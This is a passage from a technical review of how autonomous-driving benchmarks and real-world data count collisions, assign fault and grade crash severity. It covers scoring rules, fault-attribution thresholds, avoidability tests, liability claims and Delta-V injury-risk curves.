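Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a fixed object. Suppose a car hits one vehicle in each tenth of a route, and the old rule multiplied the score by 0.6 for each collision.

| Route completed | Vehicles hit | Score, old rule | Score, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
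| 50% | 5 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under the old rule, a car that parked after two collisions would score twelve times as much as one that finished the route. The new rule removes the incentive to park, but scores from before and after the change are not comparable. The official test server is inactive, so groups now run the public validation routes themselves.

Readers cannot work out a collision rate from such a score, because a fall in other infractions can offset a rise in collisions. In one experiment, Koran and colleagues gave TransFuser++ an extra collision-warning signal. Its collisions per kilometre rose by 14%, but its driving score barely changed, from 4.442 to 4.440 out of 100.

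nuPlan and NAVSIM, two benchmarks built on recorded traffic, multiply as well, but they count only at-fault collisions. In nuPlan, hitting a vehicle or a person through the tested car's own fault takes the score for that scenario to zero, however smooth the rest of the drive. NAVSIM adapts this idea to single four-second plans in traffic that doesn't react. It multiplies one term for avoiding at-fault collisions and one for staying on the road by a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to collision.

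*WAM-Diff* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists UniAD with 97.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM's collision term and 83.4 overall. The collision term leaves out every collision that the benchmark's rule blames on someone else, so 97.8 does not mean a collision rate of 2.2%. The overall score can also rank models in a different order from the collision term. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the best overall score for its own model, 93.7, with 99.4 on the collision term. A rival scored 93.0 overall but 99.9 on collisions, so the model with the best overall score lost six times as many points for at-fault collisions. Both models' scores come from a setting that picks the best of six candidate plans.

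### Critical scenarios

The collision rates furthest from the nuScenes figures come from tests in which a crash is imminent from the start. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, rebuilt 14 of the nuScenes test drives as simulations with realistic camera images. They removed the moving traffic and placed one vehicle on a collision course, so that the tested car would crash after about four seconds if it kept its speed and steering. The other vehicle is either stationary in the lane, coming head-on or crossing from the side. Each run is closed-loop and ends when the car crashes or the danger has passed, so it contains at most one collision. The benchmark's score gives five points for avoiding the crash and fewer for reducing the impact speed, but the collision rate counts every crash equally.

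*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reports a collision rate of 66.7% for UniAD over 2,000 such runs and gives its rate on the ordinary nuScenes test as 1.01% at three seconds.

The simulated images explain little of this gap. Ljungbergh and colleagues ran the open-loop test on the 14 original drives and found collision rates of 0.21% with real images and 0.24% with simulated ones. In most of the staged runs, UniAD detected the approaching vehicle at close range but failed to plan a way around it.

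Much of the gap comes from the choice of scenes. Theocharous and colleagues also built 20 critical scenarios and scored UniAD's plans on them in open loop. The collision rate at three seconds was 9.64%, almost ten times the ordinary figure, with the same model and the same kind of test. Switching to closed loop has a separate effect. After extra training on similar scenarios, UniAD's open-loop rate on the 20 scenes fell to 3.63%, but its NeuroNCAP rate barely changed, from 66.7% to 65.2%. The same training data cut another model's NeuroNCAP collision rate, SparseDrive's, from 52.7% to 28.2%, even though its planned paths moved further from the reference paths.

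The total collision rate also depends on the mix of scenarios. UniAD crashed in 33.1% of runs with a stationary vehicle, 76.8% with a crossing one and 90.2% with an oncoming one, for an unweighted average of 66.7%. Testing only stationary vehicles would have halved that figure. Ljungbergh and colleagues also tested a crude rule that brakes for anything close ahead. It crashed in 9.6% of stationary runs and in all crossing and oncoming runs, for an average of 69.9%. UniAD averaged 68.7% in that study, so the totals are nearly equal even though the two controllers fail in different situations.

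### Why neither figure is a road crash rate

The nuScenes recordings contain no crashes, and the tested model never drives its plan. Li and colleagues report a collision rate of 1.27% for UniAD at three seconds, which would mean one collision every four minutes if a car drove each three-second plan to its end. A car replans long before then and drives only the start of each plan, so it can correct a bad one. But its own small errors would also take it into positions that the recordings never show. The first effect could lower the collision rate and the second could raise it, and we can't tell from the open-loop figure which is larger.

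NeuroNCAP measures how often a car crashes once a crash is already likely. A road crash rate also depends on how often such situations arise:

$$\text{crashes per million miles} = \sum_k \left(\text{situations of type } k \text{ per million miles}\right) \times \left(\text{share that end in a crash}\right)$$

The benchmark estimates the share of encounters that end in a crash, but not how often those encounters occur. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a stationary vehicle in its lane ten times per million miles and an oncoming one 0.1 times. With UniAD's shares, it would crash into stationary vehicles 3.3 times per million miles and oncoming ones 0.09 times, so the situation UniAD handles best would cause nearly all its crashes. Even with realistic frequencies, the result would leave out pedestrians, whom the simulator can't draw, and other drivers who brake or swerve to avoid the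 car.

The choice of scenarios can also inflate results. Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one staged hazard. TransFuser++ scores 84.2 out of 100 on these routes, compared with 4.4 on the long routes. Koran and colleagues point out that the short routes don't test long-range planning and that the models have trained in some of the same towns. A short route also ends before many penalties can build up.

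## Deciding who caused a collision

Cars in log replay cannot react to the tested car. Suppose the original driver travelled at 10 metres per second, with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the controller drives at 8 metres per second instead, the gap shrinks by 2 metres every second, and the replayed car hits it from behind after 7.5 seconds. A raw collision count therefore penalises a controller for driving more slowly than the human it replaced, so researchers use a fault rule to remove such collisions.

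Reactive traffic solves only part of the problem. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, say that it reduces false collisions in nuPlan. But the benchmark's pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded paths, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. Reactive traffic also made little difference when Cornelisse and colleagues tested their 30-minute controller on 200 scenes chosen for heavy interaction. The controller touched something in 6.0% of runs with replayed traffic and 5.6% with reactive traffic, and in both cases at least half of those contacts were not its fault.

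### The rule, step by step

Many research benchmarks use some version of nuPlan's fault rule, which a program applies to the positions and speeds at the moment of contact. BehaviorBench, a set of driving tests from May 2026, comes with unusually exact thresholds. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, describe a classification that works roughly like this:

1. If the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist, the tested car is at fault.
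2. If the tested car is moving at less than 0.1 m/s, it is not at fault.
3. If the other vehicle is moving at less than 0.1 m/s, the tested car is at fault.
4. If the other vehicle is within a 60° cone ahead of the tested car, and the gap is closing at more than 0.5 m/s, the tested car is at fault.
5. In the remaining cases, mostly side and rear contacts, the tested car is at fault only if it was changing lanes. It must overlap at least two lanes and have drifted more than 0.3 m sideways relative to its heading.

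Requiring both conditions in the last step avoids blaming a car that merely touches a second lane on a narrow or curved road. A vehicle counts as behind if it is in the 30° sector at the rear. The paper is slightly inconsistent about rear contacts. They are first described as never the tested car's fault, but the summary table includes an exception for lane changes. If the word "always" in the pedestrian rule is taken literally, a cyclist who rides into a stationary car counts against the car.

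*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter rule, under which the tested car is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front hits anything, or if the contact is on its side while it is in a junction or across several lanes. The main paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), adds that a stationary car is not at fault. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of unusual driving situations, uses a third version of the rule.

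| Contact | NAVSIM | nuReasoning | BehaviorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested car is stationary | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault, except with pedestrians and cyclists |
| Other party is stationary | At fault | At fault | At fault |
| Tested car's front meets a moving vehicle | At fault | At fault | At fault if the gap is closing at more than 0.5 m/s |
| Contact on the side | At fault in a junction or across lanes | At fault off the drivable area or across lanes | At fault during a lane change |
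| Moving vehicle hits the tested car from behind | Not at fault | Not at fault | At fault during a lane change, according to the table |

Under NAVSIM and nuReasoning, an at-fault collision with an object such as a traffic cone reduces the collision score by half, and one with a road user reduces it to zero. nuReasoning also ignores any further overlap with a road user after the first contact, so a long scrape counts as one collision.

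Other papers simplify the rule in ways that change the count. *From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (2023) treats every contact at the car's front or sides as the car's fault. *V-Max* (2025), a training framework, counts any collision while the car occupies several lanes as at-fault. Cornelisse and colleagues cite NAVSIM as the source of their rule but describe only two conditions, that the other vehicle is in front and that the tested car is moving towards it. On that description, a car that changes lanes into the vehicle beside it is not at fault, though it would be under NAVSIM's rule. Their at-fault rates could therefore be lower than NAVSIM's rule would give for the same driving.

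### A side impact in a junction

Suppose the tested car drives straight across a junction at 8 m/s, and a replayed car from the right hits its passenger door. The human driver in the recording crossed a second earlier and had cleared the junction before the other car arrived.

Under NAVSIM's rule, the tested car is at fault and scores zero for the scene, because the contact is on its side and it is in a junction. Under BehaviorBench's rule, both cars are moving and the other car is at about 90°, outside the cone ahead and the sector behind, so only the lane-change test could put the tested car at fault. The tested car may well overlap two lanes, since lanes cross in a junction, but it is not at fault because it is going straight and has not drifted sideways.

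Neither rule accounts for who had the green light. BehaviorBench wrongly counts the tested car as not at fault when it ran a red light, and NAVSIM wrongly counts it as at fault when the other car did. This is partly a data problem. Dauner and colleagues tried to score traffic-light violations but left them out because the labels often wrongly showed the human drivers running red lights. Distelzweig and colleagues list traffic lights and stop signs as missing from their benchmark. "At fault" in these papers therefore describes geometry and can differ from what a court or an insurer would decide.

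### How a fault rule can reverse a ranking

Cornelisse and colleagues compared several controllers in the same replayed traffic. One of them, SMART, learned by imitating 52 days of recorded human driving.

| Controller | Any collision | At-fault collision | Share removed by the fault rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, imitation | 4.4% | 1.6% | 64% |
| Self-play without human data | 2.7% | 2.1% | 22% |
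| Self-play with 10 minutes of human data | 3.9% | 1.4% | 64% |

By total collisions, pure self-play is the safest of the three. By at-fault collisions, it is the worst.

The difference probably comes from the pure self-play controller's speed. Replayed cars seldom catch up with it, and in most of its collisions it runs into another road user. SMART covers only 88.5% of its route on average, against 100% for pure self-play, so it may often fall behind the recorded pace and get in the way of replayed cars, which cannot brake.

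The ranking by at-fault collisions is more relevant to real traffic but less certain. The paper gives the self-play figure as 2.1% plus or minus 0.5 points, and the low end of that range equals SMART's 1.6%. The gap in total collisions is wider, but the replay causes part of it.

### Could a good driver have avoided it?

A fault rule based on geometry ignores how much time the car had to react. If a replayed car swerves into the lane just ahead, the tested car hits it front first and counts as at fault, even if no driver could have stopped. Cornelisse and colleagues say that some of their controller's at-fault collisions were like this. A collision can also be avoidable without being the driver's fault, as when a driver with a green light sees another car running the red in time to brake but doesn't.

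An avoidability test compares the controller with a reference driver, a model of how a good driver would respond. The tester reruns the collision with the reference driver controlling the tested car and the other vehicle's movement unchanged. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the collision counts against the controller.

The result depends on how good the reference driver is. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, uses a "careful and competent" human driver. Waymo's NIEON model represents an unimpaired driver who always watches the conflict, and Waymo's researchers have used such a model to study reconstructed fatal crashes. Nobody is that attentive all the time, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver, whose record includes crashes caused by phones and alcohol.

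Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, show how such a driver works in code. Their main reference is the Fuzzy Safety Model, a version of the UN regulation's competent driver. It computes two risk scores between 0 and 1. The first, $p$, rises when the car could not stop safely if the other vehicle braked hard. The second, $c$, rises when a collision is imminent at the current speeds and accelerations. The model then chooses how hard to brake:

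$$b = \begin{cases} p\, b_{\text{comfort}} & \text{if } c = 0 \\ b_{\text{comfort}} + c\,(b_{\text{max}} - b_{\text{comfort}}) & \text{if } c > 0 \end{cases}$$

For example, if the limit is 3 m/s² for comfortable braking and 6 m/s² for maximum braking, a car with $p = 0.5$ and no imminent danger brakes at 1.5 m/s². If $c$ rises to 0.5, it brakes at 4.5 m/s². The model also has a reaction delay and builds up its braking gradually, as a person would.

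The researchers trained a simulated car to provoke collisions with a driving model, then checked each collision against three reference drivers:

| Reference driver | Collisions it would have avoided |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 88.7% |
| Japanese competent-driver model | 79.7% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of safe distances | 97.1% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| None of the three | 2.2% |

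For the remaining 24%, the answer depends on which reference driver model the tester picks. That is a large share for a test meant to decide responsibility, and a developer who picked the model after seeing the results could change the at-fault count considerably.

The method used to provoke collisions matters even more. The Fuzzy Safety Model, used as a reference driver, would have avoided only 7.3% of the collisions from STRIVE, an older method. If a report counted all of those collisions as failures of the controller, it would include more than nine in ten that the reference driver could not have prevented either.

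These reference drivers can only brake along their original path, so they may fail to avoid a collision that a human would steer around. "Unavoidable" here means that braking could not have prevented the collision. In roundabouts, where much of the conflict comes from the side, the Fuzzy Safety Model's share fell to 57.5%.

### A simpler test based on distance

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use language models to write collision scenarios, and they judge avoidability without simulating a second driver. They look at the last two seconds before impact. The collision is avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 m of room to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance:

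$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

Here $v$ is the speed in m/s, 6.5 m/s² is the assumed maximum braking, and 1.5 m is a safety margin. A car at 15 m/s needs 18.8 m to stop, including the margin. If it hits a stationary obstacle at that speed, it was 30 m away two seconds earlier, so the collision was avoidable.

The formula omits reaction time. With a one-second delay, the car would need 33.8 m to stop, but it had only 30 m. The rule also takes the car's speed as given, which can favour a reckless controller. At 30 m/s the stopping distance is 70.7 m, but the car is only 60 m from the obstacle at the start of the two-second window. If the car has no room to swerve, the rule classes this crash as unavoidable, even if the controller was wrong to drive that fast.

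Ghazal and colleagues call the rule a rough proxy and say they chose its thresholds themselves. With CARLA's built-in autopilot driving, 39.8% of collisions were avoidable in one setup and 80.3% in another. The setups differed in how they set the tested car's speed, so the share of avoidable collisions reflects the test conditions as much as the controller.

### Should every crash count?

The main argument for counting every crash is that how a car drives affects how often others hit it. A car whose controller brakes hard for shadows will be rear-ended more often, and most fault rules assign those collisions to the driver behind. An at-fault count would also largely miss that other vehicles rear-end driverless Waymo cars less often.

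A benchmark that doesn't penalize a car for being hit from behind also gives developers little reason to prevent such collisions. NAVSIM excludes them from its collision score, and its time-to-collision score can leave out vehicles behind the tested car. A model that brakes sharply in front of a close follower may lose points for comfort or progress, but not for the resulting collision.

A more cautious controller doesn't necessarily have fewer collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues tested aggressive, normal and cautious versions of one controller in reactive traffic. The aggressive version had the most collisions, but the cautious one had slightly more than the normal one. They suggest that hesitating in dense traffic provokes conflicts.

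Good driving includes avoiding crashes that other people's mistakes could cause, and counting only at-fault crashes would miss failures to do so. It would also remove most of the record, since Level 4 cars were the likely primary contributors in 14% of their police-reportable crashes, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

One objection to counting every collision is that the total doesn't tell developers what to fix. Xiao and colleagues argue that a collision is evidence of a defect only if a competent driver would have avoided it, and that a raw count mixes such collisions with unavoidable ones. An engineer who trained a controller to reduce every collision in log replay might teach it to keep up with the recorded traffic above all else, because that stops replayed cars from hitting it.

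Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different tests. On public roads, the total is the better headline figure. Nobody has to judge fault to calculate it, and because other drivers can react, a car that drives unpredictably will have more crashes whoever is legally to blame. In log replay, the at-fault rate is better because many of the other collisions could not happen in real traffic. The total is still worth reporting too, because a wide gap between the two suggests that the controller often departs from the pace or path of human drivers.

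### Liability claims

Insurance claims offer a fault-based measure of collisions on real roads. A third-party liability claim is a demand that a driver's insurer pay for somebody else's injury or damaged property. Dividing the number of these claims by miles driven gives a rate that leaves out most crashes the insured car did not cause.

Liability claims have two advantages over a developer's own fault rule. The people who decide them have opposing financial interests, and insurers handle human drivers' claims in much the same way, so those claims can serve as a benchmark.

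The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo published a comparison in December 2024 that covered 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 expected from human drivers over the same distance, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the 26 expected. Compared with newer cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

The property damage result is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer costly collisions than human drivers do. The injury result also favors Waymo, but it is based on two claims, and the mileage studied is about an eighth of what the fleet had driven by August 2026.

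Claims are still an imperfect record of fault. An insurer may pay a small claim because fighting it would cost more, and an injured person may be more inclined to claim against a large technology company than against a neighbour. Both effects would make Waymo look worse. Injury claims can also take years to arrive and settle, so unless the analyst corrects for the delay, recent miles look safer than they will once all the claims are in. A low claims rate is also weak evidence that the cars are good at avoiding crashes that other people start.

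## Grading how severe a collision is

"Severity" can mean the harm a collision did, the harm it was likely to do, or the violence of the impact. Suppose a van hits an empty robotaxi at 30 mph and the van's driver is unhurt. The impact was violent and could easily have injured someone. An analyst can correctly grade the crash as "no injury" based on the harm it did, or as "severe" based on the likely harm or the violence of the impact.

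### Scales for harm that occurred

American police grade each person's injuries in a crash on the KABCO scale: K for killed, A for an incapacitating injury, B for a non-incapacitating injury, C for a possible injury and O for none. The officer chooses the letter at the scene, so pain that starts the next morning may never be recorded.

Doctors and crash investigators use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). According to *A Generic Trauma Severity Computer Method Applied to Pedestrian Collisions* (2020), the risk of death is about 1–2% at AIS 3, 8–11% at AIS 4 and over 50% at AIS 5. Because the steps are so uneven, an average of AIS scores means little. A person's MAIS is their highest AIS score, so three AIS 3 injuries give the same MAIS as one.

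*KABCO-to-MAIS Translators* (Wang, 2023), a report for NHTSA, converts total counts of police injury letters to MAIS levels, using a matrix giving the share of each letter's cases at each level. No rule converts the letter for an individual, because some people with an A turn out to have only minor injuries and some with an O turn out to have been hurt. The shares change as cars and medicine improve, and Wang's matrix replaces one that relied partly on crashes from the 1980s.

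Companies that report crashes under the SGO use another set of labels, which NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* defines by treatment. A "serious" injury required hospitalization or emergency treatment, a "moderate" injury led the person to seek other medical treatment, and a "minor" injury needed no treatment. Alleged injuries also count. A passenger who goes to the emergency room with only a bruise can therefore count as seriously injured under the SGO but have a MAIS of 1.

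Teoh and colleagues warn that these labels look like KABCO but don't directly correspond to it, and they want NHTSA to adopt KABCO instead. They also judged whether a reasonable person would report each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for all 6 "serious" crashes and 10 of the 13 "moderate" ones, but only 25 of the 56 "minor" ones. If a human had been driving, more than half of the crashes with a "minor" injury would probably be missing from police records.

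Waymo handles the mismatch by requesting the police report for every crash it has labelled "serious" or "fatality". It counts the crash as causing serious injury only if the police recorded an A or a K, which puts its crashes on the same scale as the human records. This check removes "serious" cases that the police graded lower, but it doesn't search the "moderate" cases for any that the police graded A. Few such cases probably exist, because an incapacitating injury usually leads to emergency treatment.

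### Classes for harm that was likely

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, has four severity classes, from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries). Carmakers also use these classes to rate hazards during design. The classes are based on the probability of injury, so they can grade simulated crashes. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), a collision reaches S1 when the chance of an injury rated 1 or worse on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) is at least 10%. Engineers usually start S2 at a 10% chance of AIS 3 or worse, and S3 at a 10% chance of AIS 5 or worse.

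The four scales line up only roughly:

| Rough level | KABCO | MAIS | SGO label | ISO 26262 | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | O | 0 | No injuries reported | S0 | S0 allows a small chance of injury, and police miss injuries that appear later |
| Slight | C or B | 1–2 | Minor or moderate | S1 | The SGO label depends on treatment, the police letter on what an officer finds |
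| Serious | A | 3–4 | Serious | S2 | A precautionary emergency visit can count as "serious" under the SGO |
| Critical or fatal | A or K | 5–6 | Serious or fatality | S3 | S3 needs no actual injury, and people sometimes die of injuries below AIS 5 |

### Delta-V and the lighter car

Delta-V measures the violence of the impact, and for two vehicles it follows from conservation of momentum. Suppose vehicles with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ travel along the same line at velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$, where opposite directions have opposite signs. They crumple together and share a final velocity $u$. Total momentum stays the same:

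$$m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 = (m_1 + m_2)\,u$$

Solving for $u$ and subtracting each vehicle's original velocity gives

$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}(v_2 - v_1) \qquad \Delta v_2 = \frac{m_1}{m_1+m_2}(v_1 - v_2)$$

Each vehicle's change in velocity depends on the other vehicle's share of their combined mass, so the lighter vehicle always has the larger change, regardless of fault.

If a 2,500 kg robotaxi and a 1,500 kg hatchback collide head-on at 20 mph each and don't bounce apart, both end up moving at 5 mph in the robotaxi's direction. The robotaxi slows from 20 mph to 5, a Delta-V of 15 mph. The hatchback goes from 20 mph forwards to 5 mph backwards, a Delta-V of 25 mph. Real cars bounce apart a little, which raises both figures by the same factor.

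When two cars of equal mass collide, each car's Delta-V is half the closing speed. When a car hits a very heavy truck, the car's Delta-V approaches the whole closing speed. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing failures in driving automation, conservatively assumes that Delta-V equals the whole impact speed in every case, which doubles the estimate for two cars of equal mass.

The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) gives the two-vehicle formula with speeds in place of velocities. This version works only if both vehicles are travelling in the same direction. In the head-on crash above, both speeds are 20 mph, so it yields a Delta-V of zero. The review refers to an extended version for other angles.

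### From Delta-V to a chance of injury

An injury risk curve converts Delta-V into the probability that an occupant suffers an injury of a given level or worse. Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted such curves to American crash investigations from 2010 to 2015. They all have the form

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bD)}}$$

where $D$ is Delta-V in mph. For MAIS 3 or worse in all types of crash, $a = -6.954$ and $b = 0.1637$. At 30 mph, $a + bD$ is −2.04 and the probability is 11.5%.

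| Delta-V | Any injury | MAIS 3 or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mph | 20% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 mph | 36% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 20 mph | 56% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 30 mph | 74% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 40 mph | 87% | 40% | 7% |

In the head-on example, Wang's separate curves for frontal crashes put the chance of an injury of MAIS 3 or worse at 5.1% for the hatchback's driver and 1.0% for an occupant of the robotaxi. The driver's risk is about five times as high, although the hatchback's Delta-V is only two-thirds higher.

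On these curves, the chance of MAIS 3 or worse reaches 10% at a Delta-V of about 29 mph, where ISO class S2 would begin, and S3 would begin at about 41 mph. The highest severity level on another scale can describe quite different crashes. *EPSM* (2025), a metric for a car's perception system, uses its highest level only if the probability of death is at least 50%, which corresponds to a Delta-V of about 56 mph on Wang's curve.

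The direction of impact also affects severity, because a car has far less structure at the door than in front of the driver. Viano and Parenteau (2022), in *Injury by Delta V in Front, Near-Side, Far-Side and Rear Impacts*, calculated severe-injury risk separately for each direction of impact and for people with and without seat belts. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) includes direction in a planning model that represents each vehicle as three circles. The model gives each of the nine possible pairings of circles its own severity weight, so a hit on the driver's door can be weighted as more severe than a hit on the bumper.

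Wang's rear-end curves are less useful for isolating the effect of impact direction, because the rear-end group includes people in the striking car, who had a frontal impact. About two-thirds of the group's cases are also in the frontal group. At 20 mph, the rear-end curves give a 1.2% chance of MAIS 3 or worse, about half the frontal figure of 2.3%.

A larger problem is that the first row of the table shows a fifth of the people in a car being injured at a Delta-V of zero, which can't be right. The investigators sampled only crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, and the formula doesn't force the curve down to zero for gentle impacts. The curves therefore suit hard crashes much better than parking scrapes. Many cases also lacked a MAIS or a Delta-V, so the calculation used only about a third of the occupants in the sample.

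This limits their use for robotaxis, since 41% of the crashes Waymo had reported under the SGO by June 2026 had a Delta-V below 1 mph. The share ranged from 34% in Austin to 43% in San Francisco. Waymo estimates Delta-V from its own sensor data with a momentum model and uses the higher of the two vehicles' values. Wang's curve would predict injuries in about 20% of these crashes, which is far too many for such minor crashes. The 41% figure also doesn't show how severe the other crashes were, since a Delta-V of 2 mph and one of 40 mph both fall in the remaining 59%. Waymo says a comparable figure for human drivers can't yet be estimated with much certainty.

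### Why pedestrians need a different measure

Waymo rightly leaves pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists out of its Delta-V figure. If the 2,500 kg robotaxi hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 30 mph, the momentum formula gives the car a Delta-V of 0.9 mph. Grading by the car's Delta-V would therefore group a crash that could kill someone with minor scrapes. The pedestrian's own velocity changes by about 29 mph, but Wang's curves don't apply to a person with no seat belt, airbag or crumple zone, who may also hit the windscreen and then the road.

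Researchers therefore use the car's speed at impact. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) takes its estimate of a pedestrian's risk of death from a study of German crashes:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{6.9 - 0.09v}}$$

With $v$ in km/h, the risk of death is 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 km/h and 35% at 70 km/h. The risk at 50 km/h (31 mph) is more than four times what Wang's curve gives for a car occupant at a Delta-V of 50 km/h. If a controller brakes from 50 to 30 km/h before hitting someone, the crash still counts as a collision, but the risk of death is about four-fifths lower.

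### Airbags as a threshold

Airbag deployment is a yes-or-no measure of crash severity. Schwall and colleagues expect a frontal airbag to deploy at a Delta-V of about 10 mph or more along the length of the car. On Wang's injury-risk curves for frontal crashes, an occupant at that threshold has about a one-in-three chance of some injury but only a 0.5% chance of MAIS 3 or worse. Counting airbag deployments therefore excludes minor scrapes, but most of the crashes counted are still well below S2.

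The threshold for airbag deployment varies between vehicles because manufacturers set their own, and older cars may have no side airbags. Deployment also depends on the direction of impact. In a rear-end crash, the impact is to the front of the striking car, so its frontal airbags may deploy while those in the car ahead do not.

In 2019 and the first nine months of 2020, airbags deployed in three of Waymo's real collisions. The other vehicle's frontal airbags deployed in all three, but the Waymo car's side airbags deployed in only one, so counting only the Waymo car's airbags would have missed two of the crashes. The rate of airbag deployment in any vehicle is a better measure of how violent a fleet's crashes are, while the rate for the fleet's own vehicles is closer to the risk for its passengers.

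### Sorting real and simulated contacts in 2020

Schwall and colleagues' paper is an early example of a company, Waymo, sorting its collisions by severity class. It covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. Waymo included every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car.

The operators often took over before anything happened, so a list of real contacts would have made the software look safer than it was. Waymo therefore simulated what would have followed each takeover if the operator had done nothing:

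1. The same software version drove the car on from the moment of the takeover.
2. If its path overlapped with where another road user had really gone, a model of human reactions generated that person's braking or swerving.
3. If the two still touched, Waymo estimated each vehicle's Delta-V and the direction of the force, and assigned a severity class from the likely injuries.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest, together with the real contacts, came out as follows:

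| Severity class | Real | Simulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| S1, no airbag | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| S1, airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| S2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 29 simulated contacts reached S1, compared with 4 of the 18 real ones, so a table of real contacts alone would have left out three-quarters of the S1 events. The operators evidently prevented many of the worst collisions. In two other cases, the car collided even though the operator took over, and Waymo recorded the worse outcome that the simulation predicted without the takeover.

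S1 ranges from a 10% chance of a bruise to almost a 10% chance of a serious injury, so the airbag split is useful. In one simulated S1 event, a wrong-way driver hits the stationary Waymo car at 29 mph. If the two cars weigh the same, each has a Delta-V of about 15 mph, well below the 29 mph Delta-V at which S2 would begin on Wang's curves. The most severe event, a simulated crash with a car turning left across the Waymo car's path, came close to S2.

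The simulated counts depend on Waymo's own model of how people react. For simplicity, the model produced a single response in each situation, although real drivers vary in how fast they brake. A slightly slower reaction could have turned a near miss into a contact, or moved the left-turn crash into S2. The table would be stronger evidence if it gave a range of outcomes for each takeover.

### Empty cars and heavy cars

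Recorded injuries can fall without any improvement in the driving. One way is to have fewer people in the cars. If the injury probabilities for one person in each of two vehicles are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that at least one of them is hurt is

$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines the risks in this way, treating the two injuries as independent once the Delta-Vs are known. In the head-on example, Wang's frontal curves give the hatchback's driver a 66% chance of some injury and a person in the robotaxi a 45% chance. For the same impact, the chance of an injury crash is therefore 81% with one person in each car and 66% if the robotaxi is empty. The chance of a crash with an injury of MAIS 3 or worse falls from 6.1% to 5.1%.

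Real crashes fit this pattern. Teoh and colleagues examined 64 driverless Waymo crashes that people might have reported to the police. Twenty-five of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 with people inside. The groups are small, though, and the crashes may have differed in other ways.

Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Its rates of airbag crashes and injury crashes are below the human rates by about the same amount, so it argues that empty seats can't explain most of the difference. This argument is sound because airbag deployment depends on the impact, not on how many people could be hurt.

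A heavier car also protects its own occupants, partly at the expense of everyone else. Wieberneit, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks*, quote these death rates per 10,000 crashes:

| Vehicle | Deaths in this vehicle | Deaths in the other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest 1%, about 2,300 lb | 15.8 | 2.6 |
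| Middle of the range, about 3,500 lb | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Heaviest 1%, about 6,800 lb | 4.1 | 37 |

Weight may not explain the whole pattern, since heavy and light vehicles also differ in who drives them and where. But a company that moved the same controller into a heavier car could report fewer injured passengers while its crashes became deadlier for others. Waymo's injury count would reflect that harm because it includes the worst injury to anyone in the crash. Better airbags and crumple zones also reduce injuries at a given Delta-V, which benefits passengers but isn't evidence of better driving.

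A company could publish the Delta-V of both vehicles in every crash to help separate the effect of the driving from the effects of the car and its passengers. Analysts could then calculate the injury risk as if each car had carried one belted adult, using the same injury-risk curves for the automated fleet and for human drivers.

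## What learned controllers' results look like when split by severity

A simulator records the speed and direction of every vehicle at the moment of contact, so researchers can grade simulated collisions by severity with very little extra work, but few do. In the clearest recent example, Cornelisse and colleagues calculated Delta-V for the at-fault collisions in their 10,000 test scenes, both for pure self-play and for the version with a small amount of human data.

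| | Without human data | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 213 | 62 |
| Mean Delta-V | 2.10 m/s | 1.78 m/s |
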